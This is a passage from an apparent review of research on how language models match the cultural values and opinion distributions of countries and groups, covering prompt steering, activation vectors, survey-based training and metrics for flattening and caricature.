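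Two cases show why Δ_g and the final distance need to be reported together. Naming China reduced DeepSeek-V3's distance from 314 to 189, a Δ_g of 125. Naming the United States reduced GPT-5's distance from 87 to 83, a Δ_g of 4. The researchers set their looser standard for a match at a total distance of 120, an average of 20 points per dimension, and their stricter one at 90. DeepSeek-V3 still missed the looser standard after China was named, although its Δ_g was much larger than that of GPT-5, which already met the stricter standard with no country named.

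*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, by the same researchers, examined China and the United States more closely, using six models, prompts in English and Simplified Chinese, and 20 completed surveys per condition. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 did not come within 120 points of China in either language, whether or not the prompt named China. For English prompts, naming China reduced the six models' combined distance from China from 1,350 to 948. Naming the United States slightly increased their combined distance from it, from 655 to 682, because most of the models already fitted it.

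All these distances depend on a constant that the researcher picks for each Hofstede dimension's formula. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) points out that nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Suppose a country scores 55 on a dimension and naming it moves a model from 40 to 60. The distance falls from 15 to 5. With a constant 20 points higher, the same answers score 60 and 80, and the distance rises from 5 to 25. The model moves 20 points in both cases, but the constant determines whether it ends up closer to the country's score. Both papers chose constants that centre their scores on 50, which is reasonable but arbitrary. Their figures are therefore good evidence that the models move, but weaker evidence about whether they move towards the country's score or reach it.

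Asseri and Asseri avoid the problem by comparing differences between countries, in which the constants cancel out. They studied JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for every answer option rather than text. They gave it descriptions of 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched by age and gender, and compared the Saudi-American difference in its answers with the difference in Hofstede's scores. In English, the model's difference was 87% as large as Hofstede's when measured along the direction of Hofstede's difference. That figure excludes errors in other directions. With those included, the error was 62% of the size of Hofstede's difference. The largest error was on long-term orientation, where JEV's answers put Saudis 33 points below Americans, while Hofstede's scores put them 10 points above.

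This method can also miss errors, because a model could reproduce the difference between two countries perfectly and still be wrong about both by the same amount.

### Choosing a custom and acting on it

People mostly ask assistants for advice, so a model that picks the right survey option may still advise them badly. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested both abilities on the same material. They took descriptions of customs in 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work, and had a language model turn them into 9,261 everyday situations. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is for the host to put it aside and open it later.

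Three open models either chose between two behaviours or wrote advice. Two other models classified whether the advice matched the documented custom, and their labels agreed with those of human annotators about 86% of the time. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the documented custom.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing, no country named | 69.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
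| Choosing, country named | 75.6 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Advising, no country named | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Advising, country named | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |

Naming the country improved the models' advice more than their multiple-choice answers, but the advice still matched the custom less often. Even when a model had chosen correctly in a situation, its advice for that situation matched the custom only 65% to 81% of the time. Some of the remaining advice was incomplete rather than wrong, because it left the custom out or mentioned it as one possibility among several. A multiple-choice test would therefore overstate how well these models advise someone who asks what to do.

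When no country was named, the advice matched the customs of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Most of the improvement was for the countries whose customs the default advice had matched least often. For two of the models, Canada was the only country for which the match did not improve, because the default advice already suited it about as well.

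Arif and colleagues compared the models with documented customs rather than survey answers. Each situation has one correct behaviour per country, so the score shows whether a model favours the typical behaviour but does not measure how many people follow it. For example, an Indonesian who opens presents immediately would be marked wrong.

### Prompt language as a condition

The language a user happens to write in is part of the default. But a researcher who translates a question into Chinese to get answers closer to those of people in China is using Chinese as a steering condition, and can test it like any other.

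In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) did this with eight models, eight languages and ten countries. They used 144 questions from the World Values Survey and included only countries where the survey had run in a single language. The models stated a percentage for each option, so the results don't show how often a model would give each answer itself. Alignment was scored with the Wasserstein-based metric of Santurkar and colleagues, on which 1 is a perfect match.

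Matching the prompt's language to the country raised the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average over the models rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the prompt switched from English to Chinese, to 0.836 when it stayed in English but told the model to pretend to be from China, and to 0.859 when it did both. In the averages for China and Germany, language alone works about as well as naming the country, and the two help more together. These averages do not support the paper's description of language as more effective than existing ways of steering. The gains are also modest for a score on which a hedging model can reach 0.8.

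Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. They used one older model and read its answers from token probabilities, and either difference could explain why their result disagrees with other findings.

Other results on prompting in the local language are also mixed. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, prompting in Chinese reduced the combined distance from China to 1,145, and prompting in Chinese while also naming China reduced it to 1,059, but naming China in an English prompt reduced it further than either. For JEV, the model reproduced 62% of the Saudi-American difference with the Arabic questionnaire, down from 87%. Jeripity Venkata compared advice in English and in the user's own language when the prompt already named the country. The local language made Claude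 Sonnet 4.5 slightly more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly more individualist, and had no significant effect on GPT-5.4. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that Chinese prompts shifted some answers in the direction known from studies of people and others in the opposite direction.

Prompting in the local language often fails because a model can have information about a country without using it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan, where they are mostly green. In the study's tests of names, cities and local facts, English prompts that said where the user lives usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher than local-language prompts that didn't. The largest gap was 68 points,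 for a multilingual model tested in Bengali. Naming the country is therefore safer than relying on language alone, though it may be worth also using the local language where a test shows that it helps.

### A user's request and a developer's intervention

A user can steer a model only through words. A developer with access to the model's internals can also use activation steering, as the CuE study did. The usual recipe is to run prompts that mention a country and matching prompts that do not, record the internal activity at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector v, which the developer adds to the activity h at an adjustable strength α:

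h′ = h + αv.

Adding a vector for a culture counts as steerability only if the user's request triggers it. If an app adds a vector for Turkey only after the user picks Turkey from a menu, the vector conditions the answers on that choice, just as the word "Turkey" in a prompt would. If the developer leaves the vector on for everyone, it changes the product's default, because people who named no culture also get different answers.

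*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second case. The researchers used steering vectors to move four open models towards 12 "Chinese Social Values", such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The Chinese Communist Party promotes the same 12 as core socialist values. None of the dilemmas included a request for a Chinese view, and the software applied the vectors whenever the model's internal activity was similar enough to the relevant value. Average agreement with the favoured behaviour rose by about 6 points. The largest rise was for Mistral-7B in Chinese, from 63.6 to 83.4.

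This is evidence that a developer can shift a model's default towards a list of values. The researchers did not compare the model's answers with those of Chinese people, so it is not evidence that the model answers as they would. A public can be divided over values that its government endorses, and calculating Δ_g requires the public's answers.

When researchers have compared steering vectors with prompts that request a culture, the results have depended on the task. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, a vector raised the share of correctly localised answers about cities from 43% to as much as 80%, while naming the country in the prompt raised it to 100%. For short stories, however, steered stories varied more than those from prompts that named the country, and a model judge rated them less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture.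 Khanuja and colleagues also found that vectors did better in creative writing. In their best configuration, steering without naming the culture won 48% of comparisons for faithfulness against a prompt that named it, and lost 24%. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports large gains from steering for some combinations of language and region and losses for others.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested whether a vector can change one value without changing others. They turned ten World Values Survey topics into 600 two-option dilemmas. For instance, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used half the dilemmas to build vectors for the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map and the other half to test the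 vectors on three small open models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets.

On average, combining vectors with prompts brought all three models closer to the target countries than either method did alone. However, the researchers chose the vectors' strength by minimising the distance from the target country's real position, which gave the vectors an advantage. General ability also declined, and in the worst case Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 60.8% to 53.0%.

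For every unit that a vector moved a model along the intended axis, it also moved the model 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Adding a prompt reduced this to 0.53 to 0.74. Dang and colleagues note that the axes are also correlated across real countries (coefficient 0.474), so some coupling is realistic. But an individual country may not follow this pattern. Suppose a country differs from a model's default by 1.0 on one axis and not at all on the other. A vector with a ratio of 0.8 that closes the gap on the first axis opens a gap of 0.8 on the second, so Δ_g is only 0.2. Stopping about 60% of the way is better but still leaves the model 0.62 from its target.

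### The case for and against customisation

A perfectly steerable model could match two publics that disagree, which no single default can do. Steerability is also useful for tasks that have little to do with the user's own culture, such as translating a joke or preparing for a trip.

The most common objection is that asking a model to reflect a culture produces a stereotype of it. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which describing a person's demographic group did not significantly improve representativeness and sometimes made social biases worse. In the advice study by Jeripity Venkata, Japan was the most individualist of the ten countries on the survey items used, ahead of the United States, yet all three models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than those items would predict. The size of that gap is uncertain because ratings of advice and rescaled survey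 answers don't measure quite the same thing, but the advice fits the old image of Japan as collectivist better than it fits the survey.

Stereotyping in this sense is a failure to match H_g, and researchers can detect it if they have the group's answers. Such data exist for a few thousand survey questions but not for most of what people ask models. Researchers can also measure whether a model exaggerates or shrinks the differences between groups. Neither check helps an individual whose views differ from their country's average.

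A second objection is that only some users have to ask. An American gets suitable advice without mentioning America, while a user in Thailand has to name the country and, judging by the remaining gap of 7 to 9 points, still gets somewhat worse advice. In Arif and colleagues' study, when the prompt described a true custom from outside the English-speaking countries that went against the model's default, but didn't name the country, the models followed the custom only 61% to 67% of the time. Adding the country's name raised this to between 88% and 92%. With a saved setting, users wouldn't have to repeat the request, and with an always-on vector they wouldn't have to make it at all, but the developer would choose the vector's culture for them.

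The third worry is that adapting to people's backgrounds will put them in echo chambers. These experiments give little direct evidence on this, since none followed users over time. There is better evidence for a related problem, that models often confirm a user's mistaken idea of a culture. When Arif and colleagues paired a country with a false claim about its customs, only 16% to 43% of the advice still matched the real custom, and most answers repeated the claim as fact. Training on examples that correct false claims raised the share of advice matching the real custom to between 85% and 92%, but made the models somewhat less likely to follow true claims. The researchers warn that a model trained this way could dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community.

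Much of this disagreement comes from treating questions about a population and requests for advice as the same. H_g is the right standard for "How would people in India answer this?", but it is far from obvious that the answer to "I am from India, what should I do?" should match the national average. Among Jeripity Venkata's ten dilemmas, the gap between the models' individualism and local survey answers was widest for a woman's career after marriage. Closing that gap would mean giving more weight to family expectations when advising women who may have asked because they disagree with those expectations. It would be better for the model to ask such a user what matters to her, and to describe local opinion accurately if she wants to know it.

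## Matching a population's spread of answers

Distribution matching requires a model's own answers to vary as a population's do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an opinion that 70% of a population holds, which should come up 70% of the time. Describing local opinion accurately is not enough, because a model can do that even if its own answers never vary. The population is the group that the prompt names or, if it names none, one that the researcher has to specify.

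Most survey questions divide people enough for the spread to matter. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question-country pairs it examined in GlobalOpinionQA. In one example, the most common answer had only 30% support, yet a directly prompted model concentrated on a single option. Averaging the model's answers from several demographic perspectives emphasising age, gender and religion cut the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.169 to 0.019.

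Even a perfect model would not score a distance of zero, because H is estimated from a sample of people. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, resampled the respondents to OpinionQA's questions and compared each new sample with the original. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.031, compared with 0.178 for a guess that gave every option equal probability. A model that scored about 0.03 would be as close to the public as this survey can measure.

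### Three ways to read a model's distribution

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution out of a model:

- Token probabilities: the researcher reads the probability of each option letter before the model picks one.
- A sequence: the model writes 30 simulated answers in a single reply, such as ABBBAAB and so on, and the researcher counts the letters.
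- A verbalised distribution: the model states a percentage for each option.

The first test of all three methods used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads, so the model had nothing to estimate. The percentages it stated and the proportions in its 30-flip sequences were close to correct, but its token probabilities for heads and tails were far off.

The methods disagree because they require different things of the model. To verbalise the distribution of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the model only has to repeat a number. To get the token probabilities right, it has to put 0.7 on heads and 0.3 on tails. Generating a sequence of flips is easier than that, because the model processes the flips it has already written and can make tails more likely after a run of heads. It can't make this correction when a thousand users each ask for one flip in separate conversations.

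Token probabilities are therefore the best guide to what many separate users would receive if each asked for a one-letter answer, but the answers also depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely option, so every user gets the same answer.

In their main benchmark, Meister and colleagues used people's survey answers instead of a coin. They took 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and added a new survey in which 346 people each rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books. The prompt named a group, such as Democrats, and in half of the set-ups it also included that group's real answers to five other questions. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's answers and the group's.

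| Model | Verbalised | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |

A uniform guess scores 0.363. GPT-4 does much better than that when it states percentages, but much worse when the researcher reads its token probabilities, which are concentrated on one or two options. Depending on the method used, a paper could therefore report that GPT-4 predicts American groups' answers well or that it does worse than a uniform guess.

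Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = TV(sequence, people) / TV(verbalised, people) − 1.

For GPT-4 this is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or 21%, and for Claude Opus it is 44%. Some of GPT-4's gap may be noise, since even 30 answers drawn at random from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Claude Opus's gap is probably too large to be explained by noise alone.

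A verbalised distribution is a guess about other people, so it is natural to compare it with people's guesses. Crowd workers who estimated the same groups' answers on the two American datasets had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The researchers did not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are bad at guessing their political opponents' views and no one would base a social survey on such guesses.

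The book survey also showed stereotyping by the models. About 33% of Democrats said they were very unlikely to read a given book, but the models estimated 13% when the prompt named the group without giving example answers. Including real example answers brought the estimates much closer to the survey results.

### What newer models do

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem to be better at stating percentages. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Claude Opus 4.6 stated distributions with an average error of 0.142, about half the 0.271 error of a uniform guess. GPT-4's error in the older benchmark was nearly two thirds of the uniform guess's, but the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

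Producing the right spread of answers is still harder than stating it. Grief-Albert and colleagues also told three open assistants to answer interview questions in their own words as members of a group, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's options. The assistants' errors ranged from 0.185 to 0.285 when they stated percentages and from 0.372 to 0.458 when they produced individual answers. By this measure, a uniform guess would have simulated the group better than the individual answers did.

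*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most general-purpose models but the reverse in models trained on records of human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, came second when researchers sampled individual answers and last when they asked it for percentages. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how a model was trained.

Current models also struggle to draw random numbers from a given distribution. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 standard probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions. When each model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed on six distributions and the median model passed on one.

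These tests are strict. Over 1,000 flips, a model asked for 70% heads fails if it produces 74%, although a survey researcher might be quite happy with a four-point error. However, six of the models also systematically missed their targets in a task closer to a survey, which was to write descriptions of people matching the gender and ethnic proportions in the US census. The failures can also depend on language. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models toss a nearly fair coin in one language and collapse onto one side in another.

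Meister and colleagues recommend a simple workaround for simulations, in which the model states the percentages and an ordinary random number generator draws the answers from them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) instead gives the model a ready-made random draw and a description of the target distribution, and has it accept or reject the draw. The first method gives a simulated population as accurate as the stated percentages, but it doesn't change what the model answers when someone just asks it a question.

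A model whose stated percentages match a population well may still have token probabilities that don't. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two in three open models on the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Entropy, which is higher the more evenly probability is spread, averaged 0.77 for people. The average was slightly higher for the stated percentages, at 0.83 to 0.87, and much lower for the token probabilities, at 0.17 to 0.51.

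A model whose percentages are too even can closely match an unexpected population. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match out of 66 countries and territories, even though the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be split nearly evenly, as are the model's percentages.

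Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the model's token probabilities and its stated percentages. Across six models and three datasets, the average's top answer agreed with the token probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, but the total variation distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Researchers compute the average afterwards, and neither the model's answers nor its stated percentages follow it, so it is unclear which of the two it is evidence about.

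### Training on survey answers

Developers can also train the token probabilities to match the population's spread of answers, but the result depends on the training objective. Suppose 70% of a population answers yes to a question, and the model is rewarded each time its answer agrees with that of a randomly chosen respondent. If the model says yes with probability p, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. This reward therefore produces modal collapse, because the best strategy is always to say yes.

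Cross-entropy loss avoids this. For human shares H(a) and model probabilities P(a),

loss = −Σ H(a) log P(a),

and training tries to make it as small as possible. An answer that people often give is expensive if the model has made it unlikely. With natural logarithms, the two objectives compare as follows.

| Model's probability of yes | Expected reward for agreeing | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
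| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest at 0.70. In general, it equals the entropy of the human answers, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from H, which is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when P matches H, which makes it a proper scoring rule.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models in this way on the World Values Survey. The training data covered 150 questions and 46 countries, and they tested the models on unseen countries, unseen questions, or both. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average similarity score (1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence) rose from 0.613 to 0.823.

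The most informative part of the study is a control in which the prompt named a randomly chosen wrong country. The trained model still scored 0.786 against the right country's answers, so about four fifths of the improvement did not depend on the country in the prompt. The model had mostly learned how people in any country tend to spread their answers to such questions, and only the remaining fifth of the improvement is evidence of steerability.

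The same model also handled new countries better than new questions. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in unfamiliar countries, but about 0.78 whenever the questions were new. The lower score is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to predict answers to a question no one has asked yet.

Suh and colleagues worked with groups inside the United States. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 distributions, each recording how one group answered one question. Training on it cut the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA by roughly a third or more in all four models. For the largest, Llama-3-70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094, against a floor of 0.031. The gains carried over to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and to age groups that were not in the training data.

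They also checked whether their model was responding to the group in the prompt by comparing its answers for each level of education with the real answers of people at every other level. Among people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. The untrained Llama-2-7B did not show this pattern, but the trained one did, although it had seen only two of the six levels in training. This pattern is better evidence of steerability than a lower average distance.

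More data would reduce the distance, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that with a dataset 25 times as large, one of their models would reach a distance of about 0.07, which is still more than twice the floor.

They also tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models trained on the writing of different communities. It misidentified the most common answer 55.6% of the time, down from 72.7% with plain prompting. However, its spread of answers was no closer to the population's, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285, far worse than that of a uniform guess.

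Correcting a model's output takes fewer resources than changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) fitted a regression that uses the probability a model gives an option to predict the share of people who chose it. If 30% of people usually choose an option that a model gives 60%, the regression lowers its probability to 30%. A final step rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This improved the match in about 95% of the combinations of dataset, model and reading method, by 16.3% on average. People's real answers to between one and ten questions were usually enough to fit the regression.

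The regression takes only a number as input, so it can correct for a model's overconfidence but not for a particular group's preference for a particular answer. Scores fell for some groups. On a survey about science and health, the average score across five models rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand, which the models had already matched well. Naming the group in the prompt made little consistent difference, raising the average score for stated percentages from 80.1 to 81.1.

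Overconfidence also explains much of the mismatch in other models. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on OpinionQA. Training reduced its average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Applying a single higher temperature to the original model reduced the distance to 0.17, achieving more than half of that improvement without teaching the model anything about Americans.

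Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination improved, and some of the largest gains were between related topics, such as from COVID-19 to trust in institutions. Open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud* were harder. In this dataset, 100 people answer each question, such as what people read besides books. Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions by only 0.07, to 0.67.

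The side effects differed by dataset. Training on OpinionQA's lettered options made the model worse at almost all of 15 sampled topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but did not change its ordinary writing. Training on *Family Feud* improved its MMLU results but damaged its writing. The model left about one story in three unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. In one, it asked why the scarecrow had won an award and then stopped. Larger models may well behave differently, but such damage would not show up in a study that reports only how far a model's answers are from a survey's.

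None of this shows that training on surveys makes an assistant less biased in conversation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their models can only predict survey distributions, and they leave whether the benefit extends to general use as a question for later work.

### Flattening and caricature

A model can get fairly close to every country's answers and still lose the differences between countries. Suppose 60% of people say yes in one country and 40% in another. A model that answers yes half the time for both is only 0.10 away from each, but it has removed the difference between them, an error we can call flattening. A model that answers yes 75% of the time for the first country and 25% for the second is 0.15 away from each and has widened the difference from 20 points to 50, which is caricature. The flattening model does better on average distance, but that measure doesn't show which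 error either model makes.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure the two errors directly. For each question q they average the answer distributions of all countries, giving each country equal weight, and then measure how far each country lies from that average:

CD = average over q and c of D_JS(p_cq, p̄_q),

where p_cq is country c's distribution on question q, p̄_q is the average of all the countries' distributions, and D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They calculate this once for people and once for the simulated respondents, and divide:

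CDP = CD_simulated / CD_human.

A CDP of 100% means that the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Lower values mean the simulation understates those differences (flattening), and higher values mean it exaggerates them (caricature).

They tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries and on a 50-item personality test in three. For every country, each model played 300 respondents under three kinds of prompt. The first described the respondent only as an average person who was born and lives in the country. The second gave a short profile set in the country, expanded from a one-line character sketch. The third listed about two dozen traits, such as income, religion, politics and temperament. The results for Qwen3.5-27B on the World Values Survey are typical.

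| Prompt | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Short profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| Long list of traits | 0.085 | 27% |

The prompt with the long list of traits had the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, and the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven. Its answers were also the most flattened in all eight, with a CDP between 14% and 59%. The country-only prompt produced caricature every time, with a CDP between 184% and 501%.

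These percentages look more extreme than the differences behind them, because Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. When Chae and colleagues shrank every country's deviation from the average in the human data by a fifth, CDP fell to about 62%, close to 0.8 squared (64%). If we take square roots, the long list of traits kept roughly 37% to 77% of the real deviations, and the country-only prompt multiplied them by about 1.4 to 2.2.

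Grief-Albert and colleagues got similar figures for American groups such as Democrats and Protestants, using total variation distance, which needs no square root. The assistants they tested roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models behind those assistants shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Training on surveys doesn't necessarily prevent this flattening, since Cao and colleagues found that their models' answers still varied less from country to country than people's do.

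Distance scores don't reveal flattening because the models' other errors are much larger. On the World Values Survey questions, a country's average divergence from the international average is 0.022, while the median divergence between simulated and real answers was 0.235. Replacing each country's real answers with the international average would therefore introduce less than a tenth of the error these simulations already have.

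The long list of traits probably scored well on distance because it made respondents within each country more varied, as real people are. But Chae and colleagues drew the traits from the same fixed list for every country, so their simulated Kenya and Germany had the same mix of religions and incomes. They caution that this design may explain part of the flattening of national differences. The result shows that a method can score better on distance even though it loses these differences, but it is weak evidence that detailed personas always lose them. Drawing traits from each country's census would be a fairer test.

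CDP also ignores direction. If a model swapped Kenyans' and Germans' answers, its CDP would still be a perfect 100%. CDP therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how far the model's answers for each country are from that country's own. These distances need to be separate for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total.

### When to sample opinions

Distribution matching is the right target for simulating a population. A pollster who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews needs simulated respondents who disagree about as much as real ones will. If the pollster needs only the percentages, it is better to ask a current model for them directly. If the pollster also needs individual interviews to read or analyse, the answers have to vary across those interviews in the right proportions.

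The case for matching is much weaker for an assistant. Suppose 70% of a country supports the death penalty and a matched assistant tells 70% of its users there that they should too. Each user sees one reply and can't tell that it was sampled at random. A user who asks again may get the opposite advice. Only the full set of replies represents the population, and nobody but the developer can see that set. Sorensen and colleagues, who proposed distributional pluralism as a target, accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

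One argument for matching a population's spread of answers is that an assistant that always gives the same answer may push millions of people in one direction. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that outcomes become less fair when many decision-makers rely on the same system. Variety also does little harm in tasks such as suggesting names for a character or subjects for a painting, where no user takes the reply as a verdict. But on contested questions, a response that sets out several views avoids pushing everyone the same way without leaving each user's answer to chance.

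Training can also represent the population's disagreement without teaching the model to give opinions at random. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions, which score possible responses during training, so that the share of functions preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do. The paper explicitly rejects mirroring the population's opinions as a goal for the model, and says a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

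The most serious objection is that a matched model repeats harmful and false beliefs in proportion to their popularity. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a population in which 10% of people think the Earth is flat. A matched model would confidently say so in about one conversation in ten. The paper argues that this confuses the share of people who believe a claim with the probability that it is true, and that a model with access to the evidence should report the latter.

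Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers. This would exclude the claim that the Earth is flat, but the model would then no longer match the population. If the developer removes answers held by 10% of people and scales up the rest, the total variation distance from the population is exactly 0.10. That mismatch is well worth accepting in an assistant, but it can defeat the purpose of a simulation, since a study of prejudice needs respondents who express prejudice. The developer also has to decide which answers are unreasonable, which is easy for the shape of the Earth and much harder for abortion.

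An assistant can usually handle factual errors and prejudices better by describing the distribution of answers than by sampling from it. It can tell a user that about one person in ten holds a view, and explain why the view is wrong, if it is, without asserting it to every tenth user. How well this works depends on how accurate the stated percentages are. With an average error of 0.142, Claude Opus 4.6 still puts about one person in seven in the wrong category.

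## Why success on one target does not imply success on another

A model can match a population's spread of answers while misrepresenting every group in it. It can also represent every group correctly when steered to it, and still give default answers that match neither the population nor any of its groups.

### Two countries and four models

Suppose countries X and Y have equal populations. In a poll with one yes-or-no question, 80% of people in X and 20% in Y answer yes, so 50% answer yes overall. Four models answer the same question with no country named, then as a person from X, then as a person from Y. The last three columns give total variation distances.

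| Model | Yes by default | Yes as X | Yes as Y | Default from whole population | Answers as X from X | Answers as Y from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Faithful | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Extreme | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each model does well at something, and a paper about it could report that success in a sentence that seems to claim more.

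| Model | Meets | Fails | Sentence it could seem to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Balanced default; distribution matching for the population | Steerability; distribution matching for either country | "Our model is free of cultural bias." |
| Faithful | Steerability; distribution matching for both countries | Balanced default; distribution matching for the population | "Our model represents diverse cultures accurately." |
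| Reversed | Balanced default; distribution matching for the population | Steerability; distribution matching for either country | "Our model matches public opinion and adapts to the requested culture." |
| Extreme | Balanced default; distribution matching for the population; each country's majority answer | Distribution matching for either country | "Our model identifies each culture's view with 100% accuracy." |

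The Even and Faithful models show that a model can succeed on default behaviour and fail on steerability, or the reverse. The Even model has a perfect default but ignores the country in the prompt. The Faithful model answers perfectly for each country but says yes every time when the prompt doesn't name one.

When the prompt names a country, the Reversed model's answer moves 30 points in the wrong direction, so Δ_g is −0.30 for both countries. The Extreme model is closer to each country than the Even model, and it passes any test that compares only the most common answers. But it turns a 60-point difference between the countries into a 100-point one and leaves out the minority in each.

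If a model prompted to answer as a particular group gives exactly the same distribution of answers as that group, its most common answer must also be the same, so matching a named group's distribution implies steerability to that group. But a model's answers when the prompt names a country do not determine its answers when no country is named.

### Errors that cancel in a total

Suppose a researcher asks each model the question a thousand times, half as X and half as Y, and pools the replies. All four models produce 50% yes, which exactly matches the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* uses the reversed case to show that a perfect total can hide large errors in every group.

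The cancellation is not a coincidence of these numbers. Suppose a model shifts every group's answers away from the population average, or towards it, by the same factor k:

P_g = H + k(H_g − H).

The differences H_g − H, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so the pooled answers equal H for any k. The Faithful model has k = 1, the Even model 0, the Reversed model −1 and the Extreme model 5/3. A pooled score therefore cannot detect flattening or caricature, even over hundreds of questions.

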